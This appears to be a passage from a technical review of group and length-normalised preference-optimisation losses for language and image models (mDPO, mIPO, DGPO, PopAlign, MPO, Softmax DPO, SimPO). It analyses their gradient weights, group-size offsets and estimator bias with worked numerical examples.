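Many groups together can still teach the model something, because they show which responses are more frequent on the chosen side. Suppose each chosen group is $k$ independent draws from a distribution $p$, and each rejected group is $k$ independent draws from $q$. Given two such groups without labels, the log-odds that the first came from $p$ and the second from $q$ are the sum of $\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ over the first group minus the same sum over the second. The sigmoid loss is lowest when the scaled margin $\beta m$ equals these log-odds. For the averaged score this requires

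$$\Delta(y)=\frac{k}{\beta}\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}+\text{const}.$$

So a model trained with an additive score learns the ratio of each response's frequency in the chosen groups to its frequency in the rejected groups. Training on groups labelled for variety flattens the model's distribution only because the overused responses are rarer in the chosen groups.

Averaging over the responses in a group can hide a difference in diversity between chosen and rejected groups. Suppose each rejected group repeats a single digit, with each of the ten digits repeated in equally many groups, while each chosen group is an even mix of digits. Every digit is then as frequent among rejected responses as among chosen ones. The loss is lowest when all log-ratios are equal, so the trained model stays the same as the reference model, even if the reference model answers 7 most of the time.

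It also doesn't ensure that the optimal model stops at an even distribution. Suppose the reference model and the rejected groups favour A by 90 to 10, and the chosen groups come from a 50-50 distribution. With $k=1$ and $\beta=1$, the formula gives exactly the 50-50 distribution. With $k=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor $k/\beta$ is 50, so the odds of B against A are multiplied by $9^{50}$ and the optimal model would practically always answer B. The result is balanced only if $\beta=k$.

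The overshoot is worse for larger groups because more responses make a group's source easier to identify. The log-odds grow with $k$ but the averaged score does not, so the individual log-ratios must grow to compensate. With a summed score, the factor is $1/\beta$ for every $k$. Averaging thus stops the margin from scaling directly with group size, but for data of this kind the solution still depends on group size. This argument assumes that a group's source determines its label, as when one model supplies all chosen responses and another supplies all rejected ones. The log-odds would not grow this way if the labels came from a judge who was equally unsure about small and large groups.

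These formulas describe the minimum of the loss, and a short training run stops well before it. In their random-number experiment, Wang and colleagues trained for 500 steps with $k=5$ and $\beta=0.01$ for mDPO. They also added an NLL term, because the model otherwise tended to produce numbers outside the requested range. On its own, this term is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in the chosen groups, so it also moves the model back towards an even distribution.

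### The error from using a few responses

So far, a group's score has been the average score of its responses. Wang and colleagues also let a group represent a whole distribution, such as all the responses a given model might write for a prompt. The losses then contain expected log-ratios, and averaging the log-ratios of $k$ responses gives an estimate of them.

Whether a group's average log-ratio is an exact score or an estimate depends on what the label describes. If a judge preferred one particular set of five stories to another, each set's average is its score, with no sampling error. If the label means that one model is better than another overall, the five stories from each model are a sample. The average can then be an unbiased estimate while the loss computed from it is still biased.

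For the sigmoid loss the direction of the error follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so the expected loss on sampled margins is higher than the loss at the expected margin. For small errors the excess is about

$$\frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\sigma(\beta m)\,\sigma(-\beta m)\left(\frac{s_w^2}{k_w}+\frac{s_l^2}{k_l}\right),$$

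where $s_w^2$ and $s_l^2$ are the variances of the response log-ratios in the two distributions and $m$ is the expected margin. With a standard deviation of 5 on both sides, $\beta=0.1$ and an expected margin of zero, the true loss is 0.69. The excess is about 0.06 for single pairs and 0.01 for groups of five. The paper offers no correction for mDPO, since the sigmoid has no simple unbiased estimator, and accepts a biased loss whose error shrinks as $k$ grows.

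The bias is also useful because it penalises log-ratios that vary widely between responses. In the example with A and B, this penalty keeps the optimal log-ratios finite. Without sampling error, the sigmoid loss would keep falling as long as training moved probability from A to B.

### The variance correction for mIPO

For a squared loss the excess has an exact form. The expected square of a noisy quantity is the square of its mean plus its variance, and the variance of an average of $k$ independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by $k$. Proposition 1 in the paper subtracts an estimate of this excess:

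$$\hat\ell=\Big(m-\frac1{2\tau}\Big)^2-\frac{\hat\sigma_w^2}{k_w}-\frac{\hat\sigma_l^2}{k_l},$$

where $m$ is now the margin of the sampled groups, and $\hat\sigma_w^2$ and $\hat\sigma_l^2$ are the sample variances of the log-ratios within each group, with $k-1$ in the denominator. The correction therefore needs at least two responses per side.

For example, suppose each chosen response has a log-ratio of 0 or 4 with equal probability, and every rejected response has a log-ratio of −1. The expected margin is 3. With $\tau=0.1$ the target is 5, so the true loss is $(3-5)^2=4$. A sample of two chosen responses has the following possible outcomes.

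| Chosen log-ratios | Probability | Margin | Squared loss | Sample variance | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| 0 and 4, in either order | 1/2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 and 4 | 1/4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 6 | | 4 |

The plain loss averages 6 instead of the correct value of 4. The excess of 2 is the variance, 4, divided by 2. The corrected loss averages 4.

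An unbiased estimate can be less accurate than a biased one for a single group. In this example, the mean squared error is 48 with the correction and 40 without it, because the correction adds noise. Averaging over independent groups reduces the noise but not the bias, so the corrected loss is more accurate once a batch contains more than three such groups. Wang and colleagues ran a simulation with the function $f(x)=x^2$ in place of the log-ratio. The unbiased estimator had lower error at small sample sizes, and the difference shrank as the sample size grew. They conclude that the choice of estimator may matter less for large groups.

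Proposition 2 bounds the variance of the corrected estimate. With $V=s_w^2/k_w+s_l^2/k_l$ and $g$ for the distance between the expected margin and the target, it is of order

$$V\,(V+g^2).$$

The variance falls as $1/k$ when the margin is far from the target, because $g^2$ dominates the bracket, and as $1/k^2$ when the margin is near the target. The proposition applies only to the squared loss, although the paper introduces it while discussing mDPO.

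The correction also changes the gradient. Differentiating $\hat\ell$ shows that a descent step pushes the log-ratio of chosen response $i$ upwards in proportion to

$$\frac{2}{k_w}\left[\Big(\frac1{2\tau}-m\Big)+\frac{\Delta(y_i)-S(G_w)}{k_w-1}\right].$$

The plain loss has only the first term, which is the same for every response in the group. The corrected loss adds the second term, which strengthens the push on responses above the group's average and weakens it on those below. When the sample contains log-ratios of 0 and 4, the plain loss pushes both responses up with strength 2, while the corrected loss pushes the higher one up with strength 4 and leaves the lower one alone. In the rejected group, the corrected loss pushes below-average responses down harder than above-average ones.

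With fresh independent draws at every step, the second term cancels a pull towards equal log-ratios that the plain squared loss contains. When training reuses a fixed set of responses, however, the corrected loss can fall without limit. In groups of equal size, lowering the log-ratios of one chosen and one rejected response by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged. If both already lie below their group's average, this increases the variances and so lowers the corrected loss. IPO's squared loss has a minimum at a finite margin, but the corrected loss has no such minimum on a fixed dataset. This follows from the formula. The paper's simulation estimates a loss without training a model, so it could not have revealed this problem.

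The correction also assumes that the responses in a group are drawn independently from one distribution. The paper's fiction data do not fit this assumption, because each chosen group has exactly one story per genre. Fixing the genres makes the group average vary less than you would expect from the spread between stories, so the formula subtracts too much.

Even where its assumptions hold, the correction changes which model is optimal. In the earlier example, with a 90-10 reference model, 50-50 chosen groups and a target of 5, minimising the plain squared loss raises the log-odds of B against A by 4 for single pairs and by 8.8 for groups of five. The corrected loss raises them by 12.5 for every group size from two upwards. This removes the dependence on $k$, as a normalised loss should, but a rise of only 2.2 would produce a balanced model, so the uncorrected loss comes closer at this value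 of $\tau$. The corrected loss needs its own $\tau$, about 0.57 here, to produce a balanced model.

### Weights from scores: Direct Group Preference Optimization

A plain average gives the best response in the chosen group the same weight as one that barely qualified. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* uses unequal weights to train image generators. Its method, DGPO, samples 24 images for each prompt and puts those that score above the mean in the chosen group and the rest in the rejected group. It then weights each image by the distance of its score from the mean, in standard deviations.

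For example, if four images score 10, 6, 5 and 3, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2.55. The image that scores 10 is the only one in the chosen group and has a weight of 1.57. The three rejected images have weights of 0, 0.39 and 1.18. Averaging over the same groups would give each rejected image a weight of one third, including the one whose score equals the mean.

The weights add up to 1.57 on both sides, so the constant $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. But the method never divides by the number of images, so the loss still depends on group size. If the scores are only 0 or 1, all images on one side have equal weights, and the total on each side is $\sqrt{k_wk_l}$. The loss is then the averaged loss with a coefficient of $\beta\sqrt{k_wk_l}$. For 24 images, that is $12\beta$ for an even split and $4.8\beta$ for one against 23. Doubling the number of images per prompt at the same proportions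 doubles the coefficient, so anyone who changes the sample count should rescale $\beta$.

DGPO raised the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.97 on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, colours and positions. Flow-GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, reached 0.95 and took far longer to train. DGPO also did better than DPO on pairs of images in a text-rendering task. None of these experiments compared the weighted sum with a plain average of the same images, so they do not show how much the weights contribute.

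### From sets back to single images: PopAlign

Li and colleagues wanted to reduce gender and racial bias in the image generator SDXL, which drew only 6 women in 100 images of a "doctor". Their winning sets came from prompts that named a gender or race, and their losing sets from neutral prompts. The summed loss on these sets would require all images in both sets at once, so they replaced it with a lower bound on the objective that needs one image at a time:

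$$\log\sigma\big(\gamma\,\beta'\,[\Delta(y)-\mu]\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is +1 for an image from a winning set and −1 for one from a losing set. In their version, $\Delta(y)$ is the log-ratio for a single denoising step of the image generator.

After this change there is no group score to normalise. Each image has its own sigmoid, which saturates independently, and the set matters only because it determined the label. The set size $N$ remains in the coefficient, which the paper's appendix gives as $\beta'=2NT\beta$ for $T$ denoising steps. The last step of the written proof moves the factor $2NT$ from in front of the log-sigmoid to the inside. This changes the loss, because a factor in front only rescales the gradient, while one inside also makes images saturate earlier. The final coefficient is still correct. The summed margin has $2NT$ signed terms, so it equals $2NT$ times their mean,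 and applying Jensen's inequality directly to that mean puts $2NT\beta$ inside and leaves no factor in front. In practice the coefficient is tuned, and the paper compares 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 and uses the largest.

Splitting the comparison also removes the cancellation between the two sides, so the loss needs a centre $\mu$ to replace it. A loss that keeps both groups inside one sigmoid does not need a centre. Li and colleagues set $\mu$ halfway between the average log-ratios of winning and losing images in the batch. Training diverged when they moved it to a quarter of the way from the losing to the winning average. At three quarters, bias fell slightly further but image quality dropped.

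On 100 neutral prompts with 100 images each, PopAlign reduced the distance from an even distribution from 0.417 to 0.184 for gender and from 0.666 to 0.258 for race. Fine-tuning on the winning images alone reached 0.307 for gender and 0.471 for race. These results support learning from set-level labels, but they do not show whether a sum or an average is better, because the loss that produced them uses neither.

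### A different geometric mean: soft preference labels

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also puts a geometric mean of likelihoods into DPO, for an unrelated purpose. It deals with single pairs whose label is a probability $\hat p$ between 0.5 and 1, such as the share of judges who preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$. The method replaces the likelihood of the chosen response with a mixture of both responses, and that of the rejected response with the reverse mixture:

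$$\pi(y_1\mid x)^{\hat p}\,\pi(y_2\mid x)^{1-\hat p}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi(y_1\mid x)^{1-\hat p}\,\pi(y_2\mid x)^{\hat p}.$$

In the margin, the mixtures partly cancel and leave

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(2\hat p-1)\,[\Delta(y_1)-\Delta(y_2)]\big).$$

When the vote on a pair is unanimous, the method is the same as ordinary DPO. With 70 per cent agreement the margin is multiplied by 0.4, and an evenly split vote removes the pair from training. Because most pairs have smaller margins than in DPO, the paper uses a larger $\beta$.

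mDPO averages over responses with the same label, using weights that depend on how many there are. The soft-label method, GDPO, averages across the chosen and the rejected response and sets the weights by how sure the judges were, so it does not correct for differences in group size. GDPO is easily confused with DGPO, from the image-generation paper, and with the GroupDPO of Leng and colleagues.

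## Averaging over pairs and summing exponentiated scores

In mDPO both groups share one sigmoid, so every response in a group has the same gradient weight, whatever its score. In All-Pairs, MPO and Softmax, the weight depends on the response's score. Leng and colleagues compare these three losses with mDPO and write all four in terms of the implicit reward $u(y)=\beta\,\Delta(y)$, which this section calls the response's score. The gradient weights in this section are with respect to $u$. Multiplying them by $\beta$ gives the weight on the response's log-likelihood.

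### All-Pairs: an average of DPO losses

All-Pairs applies the DPO loss to every combination of one chosen and one rejected response and averages the results:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{AP}}=\frac{1}{k_wk_l}\sum_{y\in G_w}\sum_{y'\in G_l}-\log\sigma\big(u(y)-u(y')\big).$$

A chosen response $y$ has the gradient weight

$$\frac{1}{k_wk_l}\sum_{y'\in G_l}\sigma\big(u(y')-u(y)\big).$$

At the first training step, all scores are zero, so every sigmoid is one half. The weight is then $1/(2k_w)$ for a chosen response and $1/(2k_l)$ for a rejected one, the same as in mDPO.

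The average of all the pairwise differences equals the difference between the two group means, so mDPO averages before the sigmoid and All-Pairs averages after it. The order matters when scores within a group vary. Suppose the two chosen responses score 10 and −4 and both rejected ones score 0. The group means differ by 3, so mDPO's sigmoid is close to saturation and each chosen response gets a weight of 0.024. All-Pairs gives the response at −4 a weight of 0.49 and the one at 10 almost none.

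The division by $k_wk_l$ is easy to omit. Eight chosen and eight rejected responses make 64 pairs, while one against seven makes 7. *Mult-DPO* (Zhu, Steck and colleagues, 2026) uses LiPO (BT) as a baseline for recommender systems, and this loss adds up the pairwise losses without dividing. At the first step, its total weight per side is 32 for the even split and 3.5 for the uneven one. Expanding each group into pairs and training on the shuffled list with ordinary DPO causes the same imbalance.

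### Less noise than a random pair

All-Pairs has the same expected gradient as a simpler procedure. Suppose training picks one chosen and one rejected response at random from each prompt's groups and computes the DPO gradient $g_{\text{pair}}$. Averaged over all possible picks, this is exactly the All-Pairs gradient $g_{\text{AP}}$, so both have the same expected value $\mu$. Leng and colleagues use this to split the variance of the random-pair gradient into two parts:

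$$\mathbb E\|g_{\text{pair}}-\mu\|^2=\mathbb E\|g_{\text{AP}}-\mu\|^2+\mathbb E\|g_{\text{pair}}-g_{\text{AP}}\|^2.$$

The last term is the noise from the random pick. It cannot be negative, so All-Pairs never has the larger variance. (Statisticians call this step Rao-Blackwellisation: replacing an estimate by its average over a random choice that carries no information.)

For example, suppose the chosen responses have scores of 2 and 0 and the rejected ones have scores of 1 and −1. All-Pairs gives the chosen response with score 0 a weight of 0.25. The random procedure picks that response half the time and gives it a weight of 0.73 or 0.27, depending on which rejected response it is paired with. The other half of the time, its weight is zero. The average is also 0.25, but the standard deviation is 0.30.

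In this argument, both methods use the same number of prompts. With eight responses per side, All-Pairs processes 16 responses per prompt and a random pair needs two, so the same computation could process one random pair from each of eight prompts. Using more prompts also reduces noise, including noise from variation between prompts, which All-Pairs doesn't reduce. The equation doesn't show which use of the computation is better. It also doesn't apply to mDPO, MPO or Softmax, because their expected gradients differ from that of a random pair.

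When Leng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, All-Pairs had a lower and steadier gradient norm than random-pair DPO. They caution that the norm is not a direct estimate of the variance. The norm of an average of vectors is never greater than the average of their norms, so a lower norm would be likely in any case.

### MPO: a contrast between two sets

MPO comes from Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*. Imagine someone who picks a single response from all those available for a prompt, each with a probability proportional to $e^{u(y)}$. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that this response belongs to the chosen group:

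$$\mathcal L_{\text{MPO}}=-\log\frac{\sum_{y\in G_w}e^{u(y)}}{\sum_{y\in G_w\cup G_l}e^{u(y)}}=-\log\sigma\big(\mathrm{LSE}(G_w)-\mathrm{LSE}(G_l)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{LSE}(G)=\log\sum_{y\in G}e^{u(y)}$ is the log-sum-exp of the scores in a group. With one response per side this is DPO. A chosen response has the gradient weight

$$\frac{e^{u(y)}}{\sum_{z\in G_w}e^{u(z)}}\;\sigma\big(\mathrm{LSE}(G_l)-\mathrm{LSE}(G_w)\big).$$

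The sigmoid sets the total weight of the chosen group, and the fraction divides that weight among the group's responses. The same rule applies to the rejected group.

### Softmax: one chosen response against all rejected ones

The Softmax loss contrasts a chosen response with the log-sum-exp of the whole rejected group. Leng and colleagues average it over the chosen responses:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Softmax}}=\frac1{k_w}\sum_{y\in G_w}-\log\sigma\big(u(y)-\mathrm{LSE}(G_l)\big).$$

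The weight of a chosen response is $\sigma(\mathrm{LSE}(G_l)-u(y))/k_w$. Each rejected response receives a share of the total in proportion to $e^{u(y')}$.

In *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024) derived the version with a single chosen response from the Plackett-Luce model of rankings. In that model, a judge picks each response as the best with probability proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, then picks the best of those remaining in the same way, and so on. Rafailov and colleagues had already given a form of DPO for complete rankings under this model. If the data show only that one response beats all the others, the probability of that outcome is the sum of the probabilities of every ranking that starts with that response. This sum equals the probability that the judge picks it first, which gives the Softmax loss.

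The derivation is no longer exact with several chosen responses. The probability that every chosen response outranks every rejected one is a sum over all orders of the chosen responses, which means 40,320 terms for a group of eight. Zhu and colleagues mention an equivalent formula with $2^{k_w}$ terms and reject it too because the number still grows exponentially. For eight chosen responses that is 256 terms of simple arithmetic, a small cost next to running a language model. They replace the exact probability with a lower bound, which, apart from a constant, gives the loss

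$$\mathcal L_{\text{Mult-DPO}}=\sum_{y\in G_w}-\log\frac{e^{u(y)}}{\sum_{z\in G_w\cup G_l}e^{u(z)}}.$$

This loss sums over the chosen responses, so its scale grows with their number. With eight chosen and eight rejected responses, each chosen response has a weight of 0.5 at the first step, and the total per side is 4. With two chosen and six rejected, the weight is 0.75 and the total is 1.5. Dividing the loss by $k_w$ gives the same starting weights as MPO.

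### Group size as a logarithmic offset

Adding the same constant to every score leaves all four losses unchanged, even for groups of unequal size. The DPO constant $\beta\log Z(x)$ therefore cancels, and the total weights on the two sides are equal. MPO and Softmax still depend on group size, however, because they add exponentials. A sum is the number of terms times their mean, so

$$\mathrm{LSE}(G)=\log k+\log\Big(\frac1k\sum_{y\in G}e^{u(y)}\Big).$$

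If $M$ is the margin inside MPO's sigmoid and $\bar M$ the same margin with means in place of the sums, then

$$M=\bar M+\log\frac{k_w}{k_l}.$$

MPO has no offset when the chosen and rejected groups are the same size. With two chosen and six rejected responses, the offset is $\log\frac13=-1.10$, so at the first step MPO assigns the chosen group a probability of 25 per cent. Using means instead of sums would give 50 per cent. For Softmax the offset is $-\log k_l$, which is present even when the groups are the same size.

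The offset is much milder than adding log-ratios, which multiplies the margin by the group size. Doubling the rejected group lowers the margin by 0.69 under both MPO and Softmax. The change may still be large when measured in log-ratios. At $\beta=0.01$, which Gupta and colleagues used in their main experiments, an offset of 1.10 equals a difference of 110 between log-ratios.

The next table gives the weight of each chosen response at the first step. The column headings show the number of chosen and rejected responses.

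| Loss | Formula | 8 against 8 | 2 against 6 | 6 against 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin (mDPO) | $\frac{1}{2k_w}$ | 1/16 = 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| All-Pairs | $\frac{1}{2k_w}$ | 1/16 = 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.083 |
| MPO | $\frac{k_l}{k_w(k_w+k_l)}$ | 1/16 = 0.063 | 0.375 | 0.042 |
| Softmax | $\frac{k_l}{k_w(k_l+1)}$ | 1/9 = 0.111 | 0.43 | 0.111 |

Multiplying a weight by the number of chosen responses gives the total weight for the prompt. This total is 0.5 in every column for mDPO and All-Pairs. For MPO, it is 0.75 with two chosen and six rejected responses, and 0.25 with six chosen and two rejected. If the groups are the model's own answers to mathematics problems, MPO therefore starts with three times as much weight on a problem the model solves in two of eight attempts as on one it solves in six. This may be useful if the model learns more from hard problems, but it is a side effect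 of the sums, and a designer who wants this weighting could set it directly.

Whether the offset belongs in the loss depends on what the label represents. If a user picks one title from a list of seven, chance alone gives each title a probability of one in seven, and Softmax starts from the correct value. If someone has labelled the best two of eight responses as chosen, nobody has picked at random from the eight. Moving the cut-off to the best four changes MPO's offset from −1.10 to zero, although the responses are the same. For such labels, averaging is easier to justify, and it gives both MPO and Softmax a starting weight of $1/(2k_w)$.

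The offset also changes the value of the loss. DPO starts at $\log2=0.69$ and Softmax at $\log(1+k_l)$, which is 1.39 for three rejected responses. Chen and colleagues report that the validation loss of their method fell faster and further than DPO's, and they attribute this to larger and more meaningful gradients. The higher starting loss of Softmax may explain part of the difference.

### Which responses receive the weight

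When scores differ, the losses distribute their weight differently. The following table uses the earlier example, where the chosen responses score 2 and 0 and the rejected ones score 1 and −1. Training raises the scores of the chosen responses and lowers those of the rejected ones.

| Loss | Chosen, score 2 | Chosen, score 0 | Rejected, score 1 | Rejected, score −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean margin (mDPO) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
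| All-Pairs | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| MPO | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Softmax | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.06 |

All-Pairs and Softmax concentrate on the chosen response with the lower score. MPO instead gives the higher-scoring one more than seven times the weight of the other. Its loss is low once one chosen response scores far above the rejected group, even if the other chosen responses don't improve. This could limit the damage from a bad response mislabelled as chosen, provided the model gives it a low score. If all the chosen responses are good, MPO makes little use of the lower-scoring ones.

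In Mult-DPO, a chosen response $y$ has weight $1-k_ws(y)$, where $s(y)$ is its share of the summed exponentiated scores of all responses. If that share exceeds $1/k_w$, the weight is negative and training lowers the response's score, so the loss pulls the chosen responses towards equal scores.

All-Pairs, MPO and Softmax all put the most weight on the rejected response with the highest score. Chen and colleagues call such responses hard negatives and argue that the extra weight makes the model better at telling good responses from bad. Their argument depends on the labels being correct. If an answer checker rejects a correct solution because of its formatting, that solution may well have the highest score in the rejected group, and Softmax would then push it down the most.

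### Long responses and the largest score

A log-sum-exp lies between the largest score in the group and that score plus $\log k$. When all scores are equal, it equals the upper bound and every response has the same weight. As the scores move apart, it approaches the largest score, and the response with that score gets nearly all the weight.

When log-ratios are summed over tokens, a smaller per-token difference is enough for one long response to take most of its group's weight. Suppose a rejected group has eight responses of equal length. The token log-ratios average zero in seven of them and 0.01 in the eighth. With $\beta=0.1$, the eighth response's score is 0.2 at 200 tokens, 1 at 1,000 tokens and 5 at 5,000 tokens. Its share of the group's weight rises from 15 to 28 to 95 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent under an equal split. At 5,000 tokens the other seven responses have almost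 no effect on the loss, although the eighth response's tokens are on average only about one per cent more likely under the policy than under the reference model.

If lengths differ within the group, length alone can determine which response dominates. Suppose two rejected responses have 100 and 1,000 tokens, and every token has a log-ratio of −0.01. Their summed log-ratios are −1 and −10, so at $\beta=0.1$ the shorter one receives 71 per cent of the weight. It looks like a hard negative only because its log-ratio is summed over fewer tokens.

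A small $\beta$ keeps the scores closer together. With Gupta and colleagues' value of 0.01, the dominant response of 5,000 tokens would receive 19 per cent instead of 95 per cent. Chen and colleagues could use $\beta=1$ because their responses were the titles of books, films and musical artists, which have few tokens.

Length normalisation reduces the effect more directly. If each score is $\beta$ times the average token log-ratio, the response in the example has a share of 13 per cent at $\beta=5$, whatever its length. Leng and colleagues normalise their scores this way. *REFA* (2024) also normalises by length, but its MPO-style loss has no reference model, so the exponents contain average log-likelihoods per token. The loss also multiplies the rejected sum by a factor $\gamma$, which adds $-\log\gamma$ to the margin. Setting $\gamma=k_w/k_l$ would cancel the size offset, but if group sizes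 vary between prompts, $\gamma$ would have to vary with them.

Length normalisation keeps scores close together, which also makes the size offset last longer. To cancel an offset of −1.10 at $\beta=5$, the average token log-ratios of the two groups must differ by 0.22, a large change per token. Length normalisation and group-size normalisation therefore solve separate problems, and a loss with exponentials may need both.

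Replacing sums with means removes the offset only while the scores within each group are similar. Once a single response dominates each group, the log of the sum is close to the largest score, while the log of the mean is close to the largest score minus $\log k$. For two responses against six, the offset goes from −1.10 to about zero with sums, and from zero to about +1.10 with means. The sums still depend on group size, because the largest of six scores tends to be higher than the largest of two. All-Pairs and mDPO do not have this problem.

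### Deviation weighting in MPO

Gupta and colleagues also propose a weighted version, W-MPO, for data in which a reward model has scored each response. It splits the responses at their mean score $\bar S$ and adds a bonus to each exponent:

$$u'(y)=\beta\,\Delta(y)+\alpha_w\,\lvert S(y)-\bar S\rvert.$$

This multiplies $e^{u(y)}$ by $e^{\alpha_w\lvert S(y)-\bar S\rvert}$, so responses with scores far from the mean receive a larger share of their group's weight. The aim is to focus training on clearly good and clearly bad responses and reduce the influence of noisy scores near the boundary.

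An appendix of the same paper omits the absolute value and adds $\alpha_w(S(y)-\bar S)$. Suppose four responses have reward-model scores of 9, 7, 5 and 3, with a mean of 6 and $\alpha_w=0.5$. With the absolute value, their starting weights are 0.37, 0.13, 0.13 and 0.37, so the worst response is pushed down most strongly. With the signed version, the weights are 0.09, 0.03, 0.09 and 0.03, so the worst response has less weight than the one just below the mean, the reverse of the stated aim. The total weight on each side of the mean also falls from 0.5 to 0.12, because the bonus separates the two groups before training begins.

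The code printed in the paper uses the absolute value. It also multiplies the bonus by $\beta$, which the formula does not, so tuning $\beta$ in that code changes the deviation weighting as well.

### What MPO's bias bound proves

Gupta and colleagues support the use of many responses with a theorem. Let $a(y)$ be some measurable attribute of a response, such as its length. Their "alignment bias" $B^{(k)}$ is the distance between the attribute's average under the trained model and its average over all acceptable responses, when training uses $k$ chosen and $k$ rejected responses per prompt. The theorem states that

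$$\mathbb E\big[B^{(k)}\big]\le\frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sqrt k},$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest standard deviation of the attribute for any prompt. If response lengths have a standard deviation of 200 tokens, the bound is 200 tokens for one chosen response per prompt and 71 for eight. The abstract of *SWEPO*, which describes a similar method with deviation weighting, claims a bound that shrinks at the same rate.

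The theorem assumes that the attribute's variance has a single finite bound across all prompts, the responses are independent samples, and the model can represent the true distribution given enough data. The proof starts from the average attribute of the $k$ chosen responses, whose standard deviation is at most $\sigma_{\max}/\sqrt k$. It then sets the trained model's average equal to the average of these sample means over the prompts.

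That last step does not follow from the assumptions. It would hold for a model that reproduces the chosen responses at their observed frequencies, as maximum-likelihood training on those responses aims to do. MPO's loss does not target these frequencies. According to another result in the same paper, the loss reaches its minimum as the rejected responses' probabilities approach zero, which does not determine how often the model produces each chosen response. The proof uses neither the loss nor the rejected responses, so it gives no reason to prefer MPO to mDPO, All-Pairs or plain fine-tuning on the chosen group.

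The independence assumption also fits the experiments poorly. In the online experiments, a reward model picked the best two of five sampled responses, and these are not independent draws from the acceptable responses. Where the assumption does hold, the bound is very loose for a large dataset, because sampling errors for different prompts largely cancel in the overall average. With one chosen response for each of 64,000 prompts, about the size of the UltraFeedback dataset used in the experiments, a spread of 200 tokens would leave an expected error of less than one token.

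## Dividing by the number of tokens

Group losses are built from the scores of individual responses, and most still compute each score by summing token log-ratios over the response. Length normalisation replaces this sum with an average by setting $b_y=1/\lvert y\rvert$ in the general formula for the group score. One chosen and one rejected response are enough to show its effect.

### From RRHF to length-normalised DPO

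RRHF, which Yuan, Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, already compared responses by their average log-likelihood per token. As Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, write it, the loss for a pair is

$$\max\Big(0,\;\frac{1}{\lvert y_l\rvert}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\frac{1}{\lvert y_w\rvert}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\Big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

The first term is zero once the chosen response has the higher average. The second is an NLL term, which directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response and sums over tokens. In a 200-token response, each token therefore has a weight of 0.005 from the comparison and $\lambda$ from the NLL term. Even at $\lambda=0.1$, the smallest value that Meng and colleagues tried, the NLL weight is 20 times larger.

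SimPO keeps the average, drops the NLL term and puts the difference through DPO's sigmoid:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{\lvert y_w\rvert}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{\lvert y_l\rvert}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big).$$

The constant $\gamma$ is a target that the scaled difference should exceed. Doing without a reference model cut training time by about 20 per cent and memory by about 10 per cent compared with a standard DPO implementation. Meng and colleagues chose the average log-likelihood because it is closer to what guides text generation. Beam search, for example, commonly ranks candidate texts by it. DPO's implicit reward can disagree with that ranking. After DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs.

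Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model and averages the log-ratio:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{LN-DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\frac{\Delta(y_w)}{\lvert y_w\rvert}-\frac{\Delta(y_l)}{\lvert y_l\rvert}\Big]\Big).$$

Apart from $\gamma$, SimPO is this loss with a reference model that gives each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary a probability of $1/V$. Each token's log-ratio is then its log-probability plus $\log V$, so the average contains one $\log V$, which cancels between the two sides. In a summed score, the constant would be $\lvert y\rvert\log V$, which would cancel only for responses of equal length.

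In length-normalised DPO, every log-ratio is zero at the first step, so every pair has a sigmoid factor of 0.5. In SimPO, the starting factor depends on the model's own likelihoods. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1.6$, which the paper uses for one of its models, a pair with average log-likelihoods of −0.6 for the chosen response and −0.4 for the rejected one has a factor of 0.88. Swapping the two averages gives a factor of 0.77.

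### How the weight per token changes

The gradient of length-normalised DPO has the same form as DPO's, with a division by length on each side:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\Big[\frac{1}{\lvert y_w\rvert}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\frac{1}{\lvert y_l\rvert}\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\Big].$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the average log-ratios. Meng and colleagues derive SimPO's gradient, which differs only in the argument of the sigmoid. Each response has a total weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$ whatever its length, and its tokens share that total equally.

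Suppose the summed loss uses $\beta=0.1$ and the averaged one $\beta=20$. At the first step, the weights are as follows.

| Tokens in response | Summed: per token | Summed: whole response | Averaged: per token | Averaged: whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 50 | 0.01 | 10 |

The two losses are equal when responses have 200 tokens, because 200 is the ratio of their coefficients. Dividing by the number of tokens gives each token more weight in responses shorter than this and less in longer ones. It also stops the sigmoid factor from depending on length. If every chosen token has a log-ratio of +0.005 and every rejected one −0.005, the scaled margin is 0.2 at any length, so a long pair does not saturate earlier than a short one.

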